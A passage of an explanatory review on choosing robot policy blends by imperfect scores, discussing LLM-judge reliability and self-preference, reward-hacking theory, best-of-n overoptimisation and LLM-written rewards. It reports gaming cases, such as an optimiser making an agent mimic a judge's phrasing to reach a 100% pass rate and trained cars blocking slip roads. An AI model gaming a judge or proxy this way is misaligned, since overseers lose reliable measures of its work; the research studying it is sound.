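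Agreement can be much lower on specialised work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of work on a judge of code quality, checked against expert labels for 54 repositories. Stricter definitions and extra checking steps did little to raise agreement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement by 9.3 percentage points, but the judge still matched the expert labels on only 28 of the 54 repositories.

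Judging what an agent does may also differ from judging text. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on agents' use of software tools, where a call's structure determines whether it is correct and one mistake can cause others. High agreement on fluent answers is therefore limited evidence of how well a judge would assess a robot. The learned reward models tested on robots using tools did little better than guessing.

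A language model judge can score consistently and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings. It also cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings better than one large model did.

A single agreement figure can also hide how judges differ. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that three of them favoured longer answers. An engineer whose library includes a policy that produces long answers would want to know whether the judge choosing the blend favours them too.

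All of these comparisons depend on people's answers being a good standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes answer without having a real opinion, and that agreement with such answers is meaningless. For example, someone who has never thought about how loudly a robot should stack plates will still pick a clip when asked.

### Preferring their own work

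Researchers have often found that language models acting as judges favour their own answers, but a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. Yang and colleagues tried to separate this bias from real differences in quality by asking 20 models to choose between answers that two scoring models had rated as nearly equal. They compared how often a model chose its own answer with a baseline from comparisons between other models' answers. More capable models were often no fairer, and some were more biased. Asking for a separate comparison on each aspect of quality reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

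Part of a model's apparent preference for its own answers may be poor judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this with a baseline from models of similar ability. On mathematics problems, the correction removed nearly all of the measured self-preference on average, and five of the 11 models no longer showed any. On multiple-choice questions about many subjects, seven of the 11 still had a significant preference for their own answers.

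Newer models can still show poor judgement in their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. In an earlier round of tests, models did worse on open-ended tasks, including ones that involve judgement, than on clearly defined ones. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of the group's graphic style but still drew a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one. These tests measured the models' work, not their verdicts, but a model that draws a cluttered chart may also fail to mark one down when judging.

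A biased judge has the same effect on a search over blends as a poor one. If the library consists of copies of the judge, or of models trained on its writing, the blend that sounds most like the judge has an unfair advantage. The same bias could affect MaestroMotif's planner, because the same model writes and approves each program.

### Choosing by the judge's score

A judge that is usually right on a random sample can still be wrong about many of the outputs it selects. Suppose 10 blends out of 100 are good, and the judge is right about 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. It approves nine good blends and nine bad ones, so half of its approvals are wrong. If 50 of the blends were good, it would approve 45 good ones and five bad ones. A judge is therefore more useful with a library whose blends are mostly good.

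Landesberg had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Choosing the answer with the highest score achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice, even though the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many engineers would accept. This method found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Every model answered some prompts well and others badly, and the judge's scores reflected this. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Similarly, a judge of table-clearing robots might give higher scores in a tidy kitchen because every blend does better there, but that difference wouldn't help anyone choose between blends.

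In these tests the judge chose once among existing answers. Repeated optimisation can do more damage, because each round can build on whatever raised the score in the previous one. Wahi describes an automatic optimiser that kept revising an agent to raise its score from a judge. With no prior information about the judge's weakness, the optimiser began to make the agent imitate the judge's phrasing, which was an easier way to score well than precise work. On 47 contract-analysis cases, the version that exploited the judge had a pass rate of 100%, compared with 68.1% for the clean version.

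*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that these are observations from a working system, not a controlled comparison of optimisation methods. They don't show how much of the damage would remain if the optimiser could only choose among a few fixed policies. Such a search can't produce new phrasing, but it could still pick the library policy whose writing is already most like the judge's.

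### What judges are good for

The main attraction of language-model judges is that people can specify what they want in ordinary language. To stop the Merchant from stealing, the researchers added one sentence to its description. With a handwritten reward, they would have had to define theft, detect it and decide how much to subtract. A judge's verdicts also reflect some human preferences that the prompt doesn't state. Agents trained on Motif's reward were less likely to kill their own pet, and they played well even when the prompt contained no advice about the game.

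Language-model judges are also cheap. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimate that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At that price, researchers can afford to have a model judge every blend in many kitchens, including ones with a vase beside the gap.

A judge can also output a reason for its verdict, unlike a success rate or a cosine similarity. The reason may not describe how the model reached its decision, but a user can check it against the behaviour. If the judge approves a blend and cites the robot setting the cup down gently, but the video shows the cup dropping, the user knows not to trust that verdict.

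People can test and improve a judge with a fairly small sample of human scores. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 30 examples scored by people. Adding 20 of them to the judge's prompt raised its alignment with people on the other ten from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Ten examples are too few to be sure of such a small gain. Even with 100 independent examples and true agreement of 80%, the standard error would be four percentage points.

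For a search over blends, some of that sample should come from the blends the judge ranks highest, since the owner might use those. A person could watch the top few in random order, without seeing their scores, and say which they prefer and whether any is unacceptable. This takes a few minutes instead of hours, but the person still has to know what to object to.

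## When an imperfect score misleads a search over few policies

Success rates, similarity scores and judges' verdicts all leave out part of what the engineer wants. Searching over blends may limit the resulting damage because there are few behaviours to choose from, but how much depends on how the engineer combines the policies and how strongly the search optimises the score.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

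Skalse and colleagues define precisely what it means for a proxy to mislead. They start from a policy's visit counts, which record how often, in discounted expectation, it takes each action in each state:

F^π(s, a) = E(Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)),

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each count by the reward for that action and adding the results gives the policy's return, its expected total reward:

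J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a).

Let J be the return under the true reward, which captures the owner's intent perfectly, and J̃ the return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

J(π) < J(π′) and J̃(π) > J̃(π′).

In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true return. A tie on either side doesn't count.

A proxy can avoid this if it is trivial, meaning every policy gets the same return, or equivalent to the true reward, meaning it ranks all the policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is no other way if the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, an open set includes some policy and every policy that differs slightly from it, in any state and towards any action. Both returns are linear in the visit counts, so with any other proxy, some small change of policy raises one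 return and lowers the other. Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the set of all policies with close to the best return also contains an open set.

The result for finite sets of policies is more encouraging, because any true reward has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. Suppose three policies have true returns of 10, 6 and 0. A proxy that gives them 5, 5 and 0 ties the first two but never reverses a ranking. The proof constructs such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite and stopping at the first tie, since two policies must tie before they can swap places.

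*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem, which needs at least three policies whose visit counts are not all on one straight line. If the counts are all on one line, every pair of policies ties at the same moment, and the proxy at that point is trivial. The paper treats the missing condition as a minor oversight, but it matters here because the visit counts of some blends of two policies lie on one line.

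The theorem guarantees that a harmless proxy exists, but the engineer may not have found it. Hackability is also a strict standard, because a proxy fails it by misordering a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or no search would reach that pair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the current proxy. Under this narrower test, the proxy is hackable if optimising it would leave the agent worse off than following the reference policy.

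### Drawing one policy per run

Skalse and colleagues don't discuss blends of pretrained policies, so the derivation below is an application of their definitions, not a published result. When the robot draws one library policy per run, the averaging property described earlier applies to its visit counts, and therefore to its return:

J(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ J(πᵢ).

The same is true of the proxy, even if it is a success rate or a judge's mark out of 100.

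With two policies and a weight of w on the first, the return is

J(w) = J(π₂) + w (J(π₁) − J(π₂)).

As w increases, this rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same. If the two policies differ in true return, a non-trivial proxy therefore ranks all the blends either correctly or in exactly the reverse order. Which of the two happens depends on whether the proxy ranks the two original policies correctly, and a person may be able to check that directly.

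With three policies, the proxy can be partly right:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5.33 |
| Proxy return | 7 | 8 | 1 | 5.33 |

This proxy correctly ranks C last but swaps A and B. Subtracting each row's average from its three entries gives the gradients, (4.67, 0.67, −5.33) and (1.67, 2.67, −4.33), which are the directions of change in a blend's weights that raise each return fastest. If one gradient were a positive multiple of the other, the two returns would rank every blend identically. Otherwise, some shift in the weights raises the proxy and lowers the true return. Here, moving a tenth of the weight from A to B raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true return by 0.4.

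This is a much stricter requirement than ranking the library correctly. The proxy that scores the three policies 5, 5 and 0 was harmless for choosing among them, but it can misorder their blends. It gives 5 to policy B and 4.5 to a blend of nine-tenths A and one-tenth C, although their true returns are 6 and 9. A coarse search tolerates small errors in the proxy. If the weights are multiples of 0.1 and the proxy scores A and C correctly, it reverses no pair of blends as long as its score for B is between 5.8 and 6.2.

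Misordering some pair of blends need not hurt the owner, who only gets the blend that the search ranks highest. A blend's proxy score is a weighted average of its policies' scores, so a single library policy always gets the highest score, perhaps tied with other policies or blends. In the table, the search picks B and the owner gets 6 instead of 10. With a worse proxy, it might pick C. The loss can't exceed the gap between the best and worst policies in the library, which is 10 here.

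A side condition, such as the ten-minute limit for the table-clearing robot, can make the winner a mixture of policies rather than a single one, but its true return still lies between those of the best and worst policies in the library. The owner can therefore check before any search whether the worst policy would be tolerable every evening. If it would, no search criterion can do much harm.

### When a blend does something new

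The bound fails if the engineer averages actions instead. Suppose a vase stands in the robot's path. One policy steers 30 degrees to the left of it and the other 30 degrees to the right, and each has a true return of 10. With equal weights, the average command sends the robot straight into the vase, for a true return of −100. The loss is 110, even though the gap between the best and worst library policies is zero.

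A search for the fastest blend would favour this one because the straight path is the shortest, although a search that counted breakages would reject it. Testing the original policies alone could not have revealed the problem with using speed as the criterion, since both avoid the vase.

Multiplying probabilities can have the same effect. Suppose the two policies' steering angles follow equally wide bell curves, one centred on the left and the other on the right. Their equally weighted product is a bell curve centred on the vase.

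Mixing the probabilities of separate actions at every step avoids the middle course, but the agent can then switch between policies partway. In a hallway example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent that draws "always left" or "always right" once keeps to its direction, whereas one that mixes their action probabilities chooses again at every step. Suppose the robot needs two steps to the same side to clear the vase. If it chooses left with probability w each time, it hits the vase with probability 2w(1 − w), which is zero for either policy alone and one half for an equal blend. The return is therefore not linear in the weights, and it can fall below that of every policy in the library.

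Some systems train a network to choose different policy weights in each state. Suppose the robot has only two actions, and two policies give them different probabilities in every state. The network can then produce, in each state, any action probabilities between those of the two policies. These blends contain an open set, so by Skalse and colleagues' first theorem, every non-trivial proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or hackable. With more actions, the blends contain an open set only if there are at least as many policies as actions. Having few policies therefore doesn't by itself prevent hacking, though the damage may still be smaller than in ordinary training because each action's probability stays within the range that the library policies span.

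Running the search in a simulator adds another source of error, even if the reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies cases in which the policy that scores higher in the simulator is worse in reality. Even for a finite set of policies, a harmless imperfect simulator may not exist. However, the paper also proves a limit on the size of these reversals that holds for any set of policies, and so for every kind of blend. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the simulator's probability for any outcome of a step is off by at most one percentage point. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and a blend that beats another by more than about 0.83 points in the simulator can't be worse by more than 0.83 in reality. With γ = 0.99, the highest return is 100 and the limit rises to about 50, because small errors accumulate over a longer run.

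### Searching harder

The simplest way to study search strength is best-of-n selection: draw n candidates at random and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Engineers often do this with a language model's answers. As n grows, the selected answers become less typical of the model. The KL divergence introduced earlier measures this change, here in nats, the units that natural logarithms give. It is at most

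ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 1.84 nats for n = 16. Researchers had often used this expression as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound.

The bound is loose when there are few possible outcomes. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, for which the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however large n is. With three equally likely policies the limit is ln 3, or 1.10, and 16 draws already reach about 1.09. By then the draws almost certainly include the highest-scoring policy, so more draws change almost nothing. A small library therefore limits the divergence, but a search reaches that limit quickly.

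Best-of-n also can't make any candidate more than n times as likely as it was before selection, while reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. If one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, at most 1.6% of the answers selected with n = 16 can contain it.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study what happens to true quality as n grows. They give each candidate a rank u from 0 to 1 by its proxy score. If r(u) is the true reward at rank u, best-of-n earns on average

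f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

A larger n puts more weight on the highest ranks, so the result depends increasingly on how well the proxy works there. Suppose true reward equals the rank up to 0.9, but the top tenth of candidates have exploited a flaw and are worth nothing:

| Candidates drawn (n) | Average proxy rank | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
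| 50 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

A little selection helps, because most high-ranked candidates are good. Beyond three draws, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem is that f(n) changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, or do one and then the other. They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose true reward is 1 for ranks from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.99 to 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. The average is then 0.51 for one draw, 0.07 for six and 0.70 for 255, after which it falls towards zero, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds if r(u) rises to a single peak and then falls, as in the table. An engineer who doesn't know the shape of r(u) can't rule out a later decline because the results have improved so far.

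In one experiment, the researchers took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward at the top of the proxy's range. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, a softer selection rule obtained about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards. The softer rule chooses candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λ × its proxy score), so a larger λ makes the choice follow the proxy more closely.

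They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels deliberately corrupted. A separate reward model served as the true reward. In some cases true reward again rose and then fell as n increased, and choosing λ or n well avoided the decline. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all. Finding the best setting requires true scores for a sample of outputs, which someone still has to provide.

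If the robot uses the softer rule's probabilities to draw one of the three policies in the earlier table, the result is a per-run blend. With λ = 0, the blend is an equal mix and its true return is 5.33. With λ = 0.5, the weights are about 0.37, 0.61 and 0.02, and the true return rises to 7.37. As λ grows further, the blend approaches policy B and the return falls toward 6. Here, following the flawed proxy loosely beats both ignoring it and following it completely, but the engineer wouldn't know to choose λ = 0.5 without some true returns.

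Selection errors depend on the extremes of the score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) explains that a learned reward can be accurate on a model's typical outputs but inaccurate on those that best-of-n selects. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. If scores follow bell curves, incorrect answers can win even with a lower average when their scores vary widely. The contest develops slowly as n grows, because the highest of n draws from a bell curve rises slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard bound of √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.35 for 16 draws and 3.72 for 1,000.

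These results assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, so they apply directly to a search that tries random blend weights. A grid of 11 weights tests each blend once, so the results are only a guide to what may happen in that search. They are a weaker guide to evolutionary merging, whose candidates are not independent.

### Filtering before choosing

An engineer could try to make a flawed proxy safer by first discarding any blend that fails a safety check. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show how this can fail in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. The check lets a few unsafe candidates through, and the search for a high score may then favour them.

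In their toy example, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the check, 1% are unsafe but pass, and the check correctly rejects the other 60%. Unsafe candidates are worth less, but the reward model's errors on them vary five times as much. The share of accepted choices that are unsafe rises from about 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws, because the highest score then almost always belongs to an unsafe candidate with a large error that raises its score. The average true reward falls from 0.79 to 0.20.

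The effect was smaller with real language models. The researchers generated 256 responses to each of 714 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. One model filtered the responses, a reward model ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier judged which were unsafe. The share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one response to 13.4% with 256. With the same responses and filter but a different reward model, the share fell to 6.8%. The filter made the same mistakes in both cases, so the difference came from the ranking.

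A search over blends can go wrong when the faults that the check misses tend to occur in blends that score well. Suppose the check misses light bumps against furniture, and the search looks for the fastest blend. Cutting corners saves time but causes light bumps, so the search will tend to choose blends that the check should have rejected.

Wachi and colleagues also bound the damage for any selection rule that doesn't concentrate too heavily on a few candidates. If a fraction κ of the candidates that pass are unsafe, the probability P of choosing an unsafe one satisfies

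|P − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ)),

where C measures concentration and equals 1 for a random choice. Always choosing the same one of K equally likely policies gives C = K. If three policies pass the check and one is unsafe, the bound then allows P to be 100%, so it gives no protection. Drawing among the three with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives C = 1.14 and limits P to 51%. Spreading the weights limits the damage from a bad policy, but it also guarantees that the robot will sometimes use one if it is in the library.

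### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask how far an agent can move from a policy its designers already trust. They assume that the proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r over the states this base policy visits and the actions it takes there. Reward hacking then means optimising the proxy but earning less true reward than the base policy does.

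One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. Under normal driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But cars trained on speed alone learned to block the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic moving freely while the drivers stuck behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation under normal driving did not reveal the problem.

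The researchers prove a lower bound on the true gain. Let ΔJ and ΔJ̃ be a policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward per step, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

ΔJ ≥ (1/r) (ΔJ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visit counts differ from the base policy's, and it grows quickly if the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. The bound suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty for this difference. Language-model training usually penalises differences in action probabilities instead. The table compares the two penalties in the traffic simulator and an insulin-dosing simulator, using χ² and the best penalty strength for each. It lists median true returns in thousands, and higher is better.

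| Policy | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on differences in actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on differences in visit counts | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

The insulin results show that keeping an agent's actions close to the base policy's does not guarantee a safe outcome. The proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, so the agent learned to give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Over time, these small differences moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

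The theorem also applies to blends that draw one policy per run, although Laidlaw and colleagues don't use it this way. If the base is an equal mix of K library policies, no other mix of them can visit any state and action more than K times as often, so χ² is at most K − 1. With three policies and a correlation of 0.9, the subtracted term is at most √(0.19 × 2), or about 0.62. Any blend that beats the equal mix by more than 0.62 standard deviations on the proxy must therefore also beat it in true reward. Blends of policies that differ only moderately may never reach that threshold, and the bound then doesn't guarantee any improvement in true reward.

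*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) makes the same assumption, but considers every possible true reward with the given correlation to the proxy and trains the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. A search could choose blend weights the same way, but the engineer would still need some true scores to estimate the correlation.

Neither approach covers the robot that averages its steering commands. The base policy always goes around the vase, so it never visits the states in which the robot hits it. The theorem applies only if the new policy does things the base policy sometimes does, and a correlation from the base policy's runs gives no information about collisions. The engineer has to run the blend and check the vase to find out whether the proxy still works for it.

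## What is saved compared with reward engineering

An engineer who writes a reward also has to run the result and check what happened to the vase, so the work composition requires should be compared with the work of reward engineering. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (Hansen, S V and colleagues, 2024) comes close to a controlled comparison. It compares two agents trained on the same simple rewards, only one of which had a pretrained repertoire of human movement.

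### The same reward with and without a repertoire

Both agents control a simulated humanoid with 56 joints. TD-MPC2, a standard algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model of the simulator, sets every joint directly. Puppeteer has two levels. The lower level learned from 836 recordings of human motion to move the head, hands and feet to requested positions, and it stays fixed afterwards. For each task, the upper level learns to maximise the reward by sending the lower level 15 numbers at a time that specify those positions. Both levels are also TD-MPC2 agents, with the same settings as the single-level agent.

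In three of the eight tasks (stand, walk and run), the agent had no camera and earned reward for moving in any direction. In the other five, it used a camera to follow a corridor, jump hurdles, jump gaps, climb stairs or get around walls, and earned reward proportional to its forward speed. An episode ended after 500 steps, or earlier if anything but a foot touched the floor. The researchers added no reward for posture or style, but the floor rule partly served the same purpose. Without it, TD-MPC2's behaviour became highly unrealistic.

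TD-MPC2 and Puppeteer earned similar returns on seven tasks. TD-MPC2 earned more on the stairs because it learned to "roll" up them while Puppeteer walked. The floor rule didn't prevent the rolling, perhaps because the steps didn't count as floor.

Forty-six students then watched ten pairs of short clips, two pairs from each camera task, and said which clip in each pair looked more natural and human-like. Of the 460 answers, 449 favoured Puppeteer, nine were ties and two favoured TD-MPC2, which the paper's main text rounds to 0%. The paper says the preference was especially pronounced on the stairs, but in its own table Puppeteer's share was lowest on that task, at 86 of 92 answers. Everyone watched the same ten pairs, so the result is very strong evidence about those clips but weaker evidence about how the agents usually move.

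Puppeteer was trained to maximise reward, but it walked even though rolling earned more. A pretrained repertoire can therefore prevent a reward hack. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the motion data from that of controlling the body through 15 numbers instead of 56 joints. The data probably matter a lot, since people also found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like than those of an agent that earned more reward.

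However, Puppeteer is still trained with rewards. Its upper level trains for about four days per task, and someone had to choose to reward forward speed. Natural movement is also only part of what a user wants, since a humanoid could look just as human while running into a vase as it would running past it.

### How people get rewards wrong

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 surveyed reinforcement-learning practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error. It also describes an experiment in which the researchers watched 30 people design rewards this way. Most were graduate students who had studied or used reinforcement learning.

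In the task, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a training algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One correct reward was 1 point when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. But 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate, and 16 of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid.

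One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

This is reasonable as a ranking of situations, but the agent maximises a total over time. It collects 0.3 on most steps if it stays at the water and keeps drinking, whereas if it sets off for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and have to walk back at −1 per step. The best policy for this reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. Of the 30 participants, 83% set their numbers by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up.

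Anyone watching that agent would see the mistake immediately, which is a good argument for choosing among finished behaviours. But the participants could also train agents and see the results, and at least 11 of them still submitted a reward that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite ones. Each training run placed the food and water at random, so a participant who trained only a few agents may never have seen them in opposite corners. An owner who picks a blend after watching it in one kitchen can likewise miss a failure that would appear in another.

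Booth and colleagues also found that rewards suit the algorithm they were tuned with. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate test of 5,196 rewards, changing only the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 ranked the rewards almost unrelatedly to before (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.07). These results all come from one grid, chosen because its true goal is easy to state, and the goals of most real tasks are harder to state.

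### Letting a language model write the reward

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as finding

R* = argmax_R S(L(E, R), I),

where I is the user's instruction, E is the simulator, and L is a training algorithm that turns a reward R into a policy. S scores how well the finished policy follows the instruction. The search over blends had the form w* = argmax_w S(blend(w)). Both searches need an S, and composition removes R and L.

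Reward engineering needs R even when S already specifies the desired behavior, because training needs a signal at nearly every step. On its tabletop tasks, the Reward Design Agent (RDA) tries 20 candidates per search and trains each for 50 million steps, for a total of a billion steps. No person or large model could judge every step, so someone has to translate the judgement into a formula that a computer can evaluate with very little computation. Specification gaming often starts in that translation. Composition skips this step, but an error in S affects both methods.

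RDA first has GPT-5 split the instruction into subtasks and write several reward functions as code. After a policy has trained on each reward function, GPT-5 looks at images from three runs per policy and marks every subtask as failed, partly done or done. It keeps the reward function with the best average, revises the subtasks and the code, and repeats this for five rounds.

The researchers compared it with the benchmarks' own handwritten rewards and with Eureka, an earlier system whose language model sees only numerical training statistics. They used 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a simulated humanoid. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated how well videos of the final policies followed the instructions:

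| Source of the reward | Tabletop: follows instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: follows instruction | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark designers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

One humanoid task was to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward produced a humanoid that threw the package. Under RDA's early policy, the humanoid always got the package to the target, but by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and changed the code so that the reward for moving the package was proportional to the contact of whichever hand was touching it less. The rating rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search. The success rate could not have shown any improvement because it was already perfect.

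The comparison with handwritten rewards is probably biased in favor of the language models. RDA and Eureka searched for rewards that worked with the researchers' training algorithm, whereas the benchmark designers wrote theirs without knowing which algorithm would be used. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that this difference alone could put the handwritten rewards at a serious disadvantage.

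### A judge is still needed

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between a policy and the user's intent by an "implicit human criterion", which its search never evaluates directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro stands in for that criterion by watching videos of each trained policy and describing what is wrong. The system saves every reward, policy and description in a tree, so that the language model writing the next reward can return to an earlier attempt if later changes made things worse.

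They tested it on seven movement tasks, such as making a robot dog trot or a four-legged "ant" crawl sideways. A panel of three other models rated the results 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for the best of five earlier systems. The search history seems to matter. On three of the tasks, the average rating fell from 3.98 to 2.80 without it, and to 1.84 when the video feedback was also removed. However, the repeated tests reran the selected policies rather than the searches, so some of the difference could be due to luck in the searches.

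People favored ROOT over the earlier systems by much less than the panel of models did. On the same three tasks, people preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the panel gave ROOT 3.98 and the five other systems an average of about 2.9. The panel also rated one system's trot 3.94 out of 5, although a measure that combined speed, smoothness, staying upright and foot timing gave it 0%. That measure has limits too, because people preferred ROOT's crab-crawl overall even though another system scored higher on foot contacts. A search over blends that used any of these judges would be subject to the same disagreements.

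An engineer can avoid using a judge by having a language model write a reward once and trusting it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this on simulators of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. They scored how closely Gemini 3's reward matched the true reward in ranking 500 runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For an insulin reward that put health risks first, Gemini 3's reward scored only 0.27 when written from a realistic description of the goals. It scored 0.21 when written from a description by a model that had seen the true reward's code, so more detail did not help.

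### Which savings hold up

Composition can need more evaluations than reward engineering and still take less time, because its candidates need no training. A tabletop search by RDA judges only 60 runs (20 policies, three runs each) but takes 20 to 40 hours on a powerful graphics card, and a search for a humanoid task takes 240 to 360. The robot-arm search over 11 weights needed 1,100 runs but took about 2.5 hours. The systems solved different tasks on different hardware, so the comparison of times is only a rough guide. But the saving in training is real, and it matters for quality too. When Lee and colleagues allowed RDA eight candidate rewards per round instead of one in their follow-up tests, the success rate rose from 20% to 100%. A method that can test candidates quickly can try more of them, although each extra candidate also gives a flawed judge another chance to pick a bad one.

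There is fairly good evidence that people and models judge whole outcomes better than they write formulas. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to write a reward from a description, and also had it compare pairs of imagined outcomes using the same description. In a pandemic comparison, for example, one outcome might have few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and the other more cases under looser rules. A program then fitted reward weights to the model's choices. For the insulin reward, the score was 0.27 when Gemini wrote the reward and 0.85 when it compared outcomes. Both methods did well (0.94 and 0.95) when the true reward was the average speed of traffic, but comparing outcomes did worse on the other traffic reward, which trades speed against safe distances. The comparisons also used many more queries and a more careful procedure for choosing features, so the results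 don't fully isolate the effect of judging outcomes.

But this result also weakens composition's claim to the advantage, because the method produces an ordinary reward function. People can judge outcomes instead of writing formulas and still train a policy. With composition, they can also judge the policy they will actually use. A user who accepts a blend has already seen it act, at least in the situations they tested, whereas a user who compares outcomes to train a reward has to trust that a new policy will carry it out as intended.

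A bounded repertoire offers protection, and either approach can use one. If a robot draws one policy per run, the bound on its loss depends only on its library, not on the search criterion. Puppeteer shows a similar benefit in practice with an agent trained on a reward. An engineer worried about strange movements could therefore keep the reward and restrict the actions. This protection is weaker than the bound in one respect, because an upper level that trains for days can combine familiar movements in ways that no search over a few weights would find.

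Changes to a blend are easy to reverse. This follows from how composition works rather than from any experiment. If the owner dislikes today's blend, she can restore yesterday's weights in seconds. Reward engineers can do nearly the same, because ROOT saves every trained policy and RDA keeps its best one. But if the owner wants something in between, such as a slightly quieter setting, she can try a new blend at once, while a reward engineer has to change a coefficient and train again, unless the agent was built to accept reward weights as an input. Small changes in weights don't guarantee small changes in behaviour, though, and neither method can undo damage the agent has already done, such as breaking a vase.

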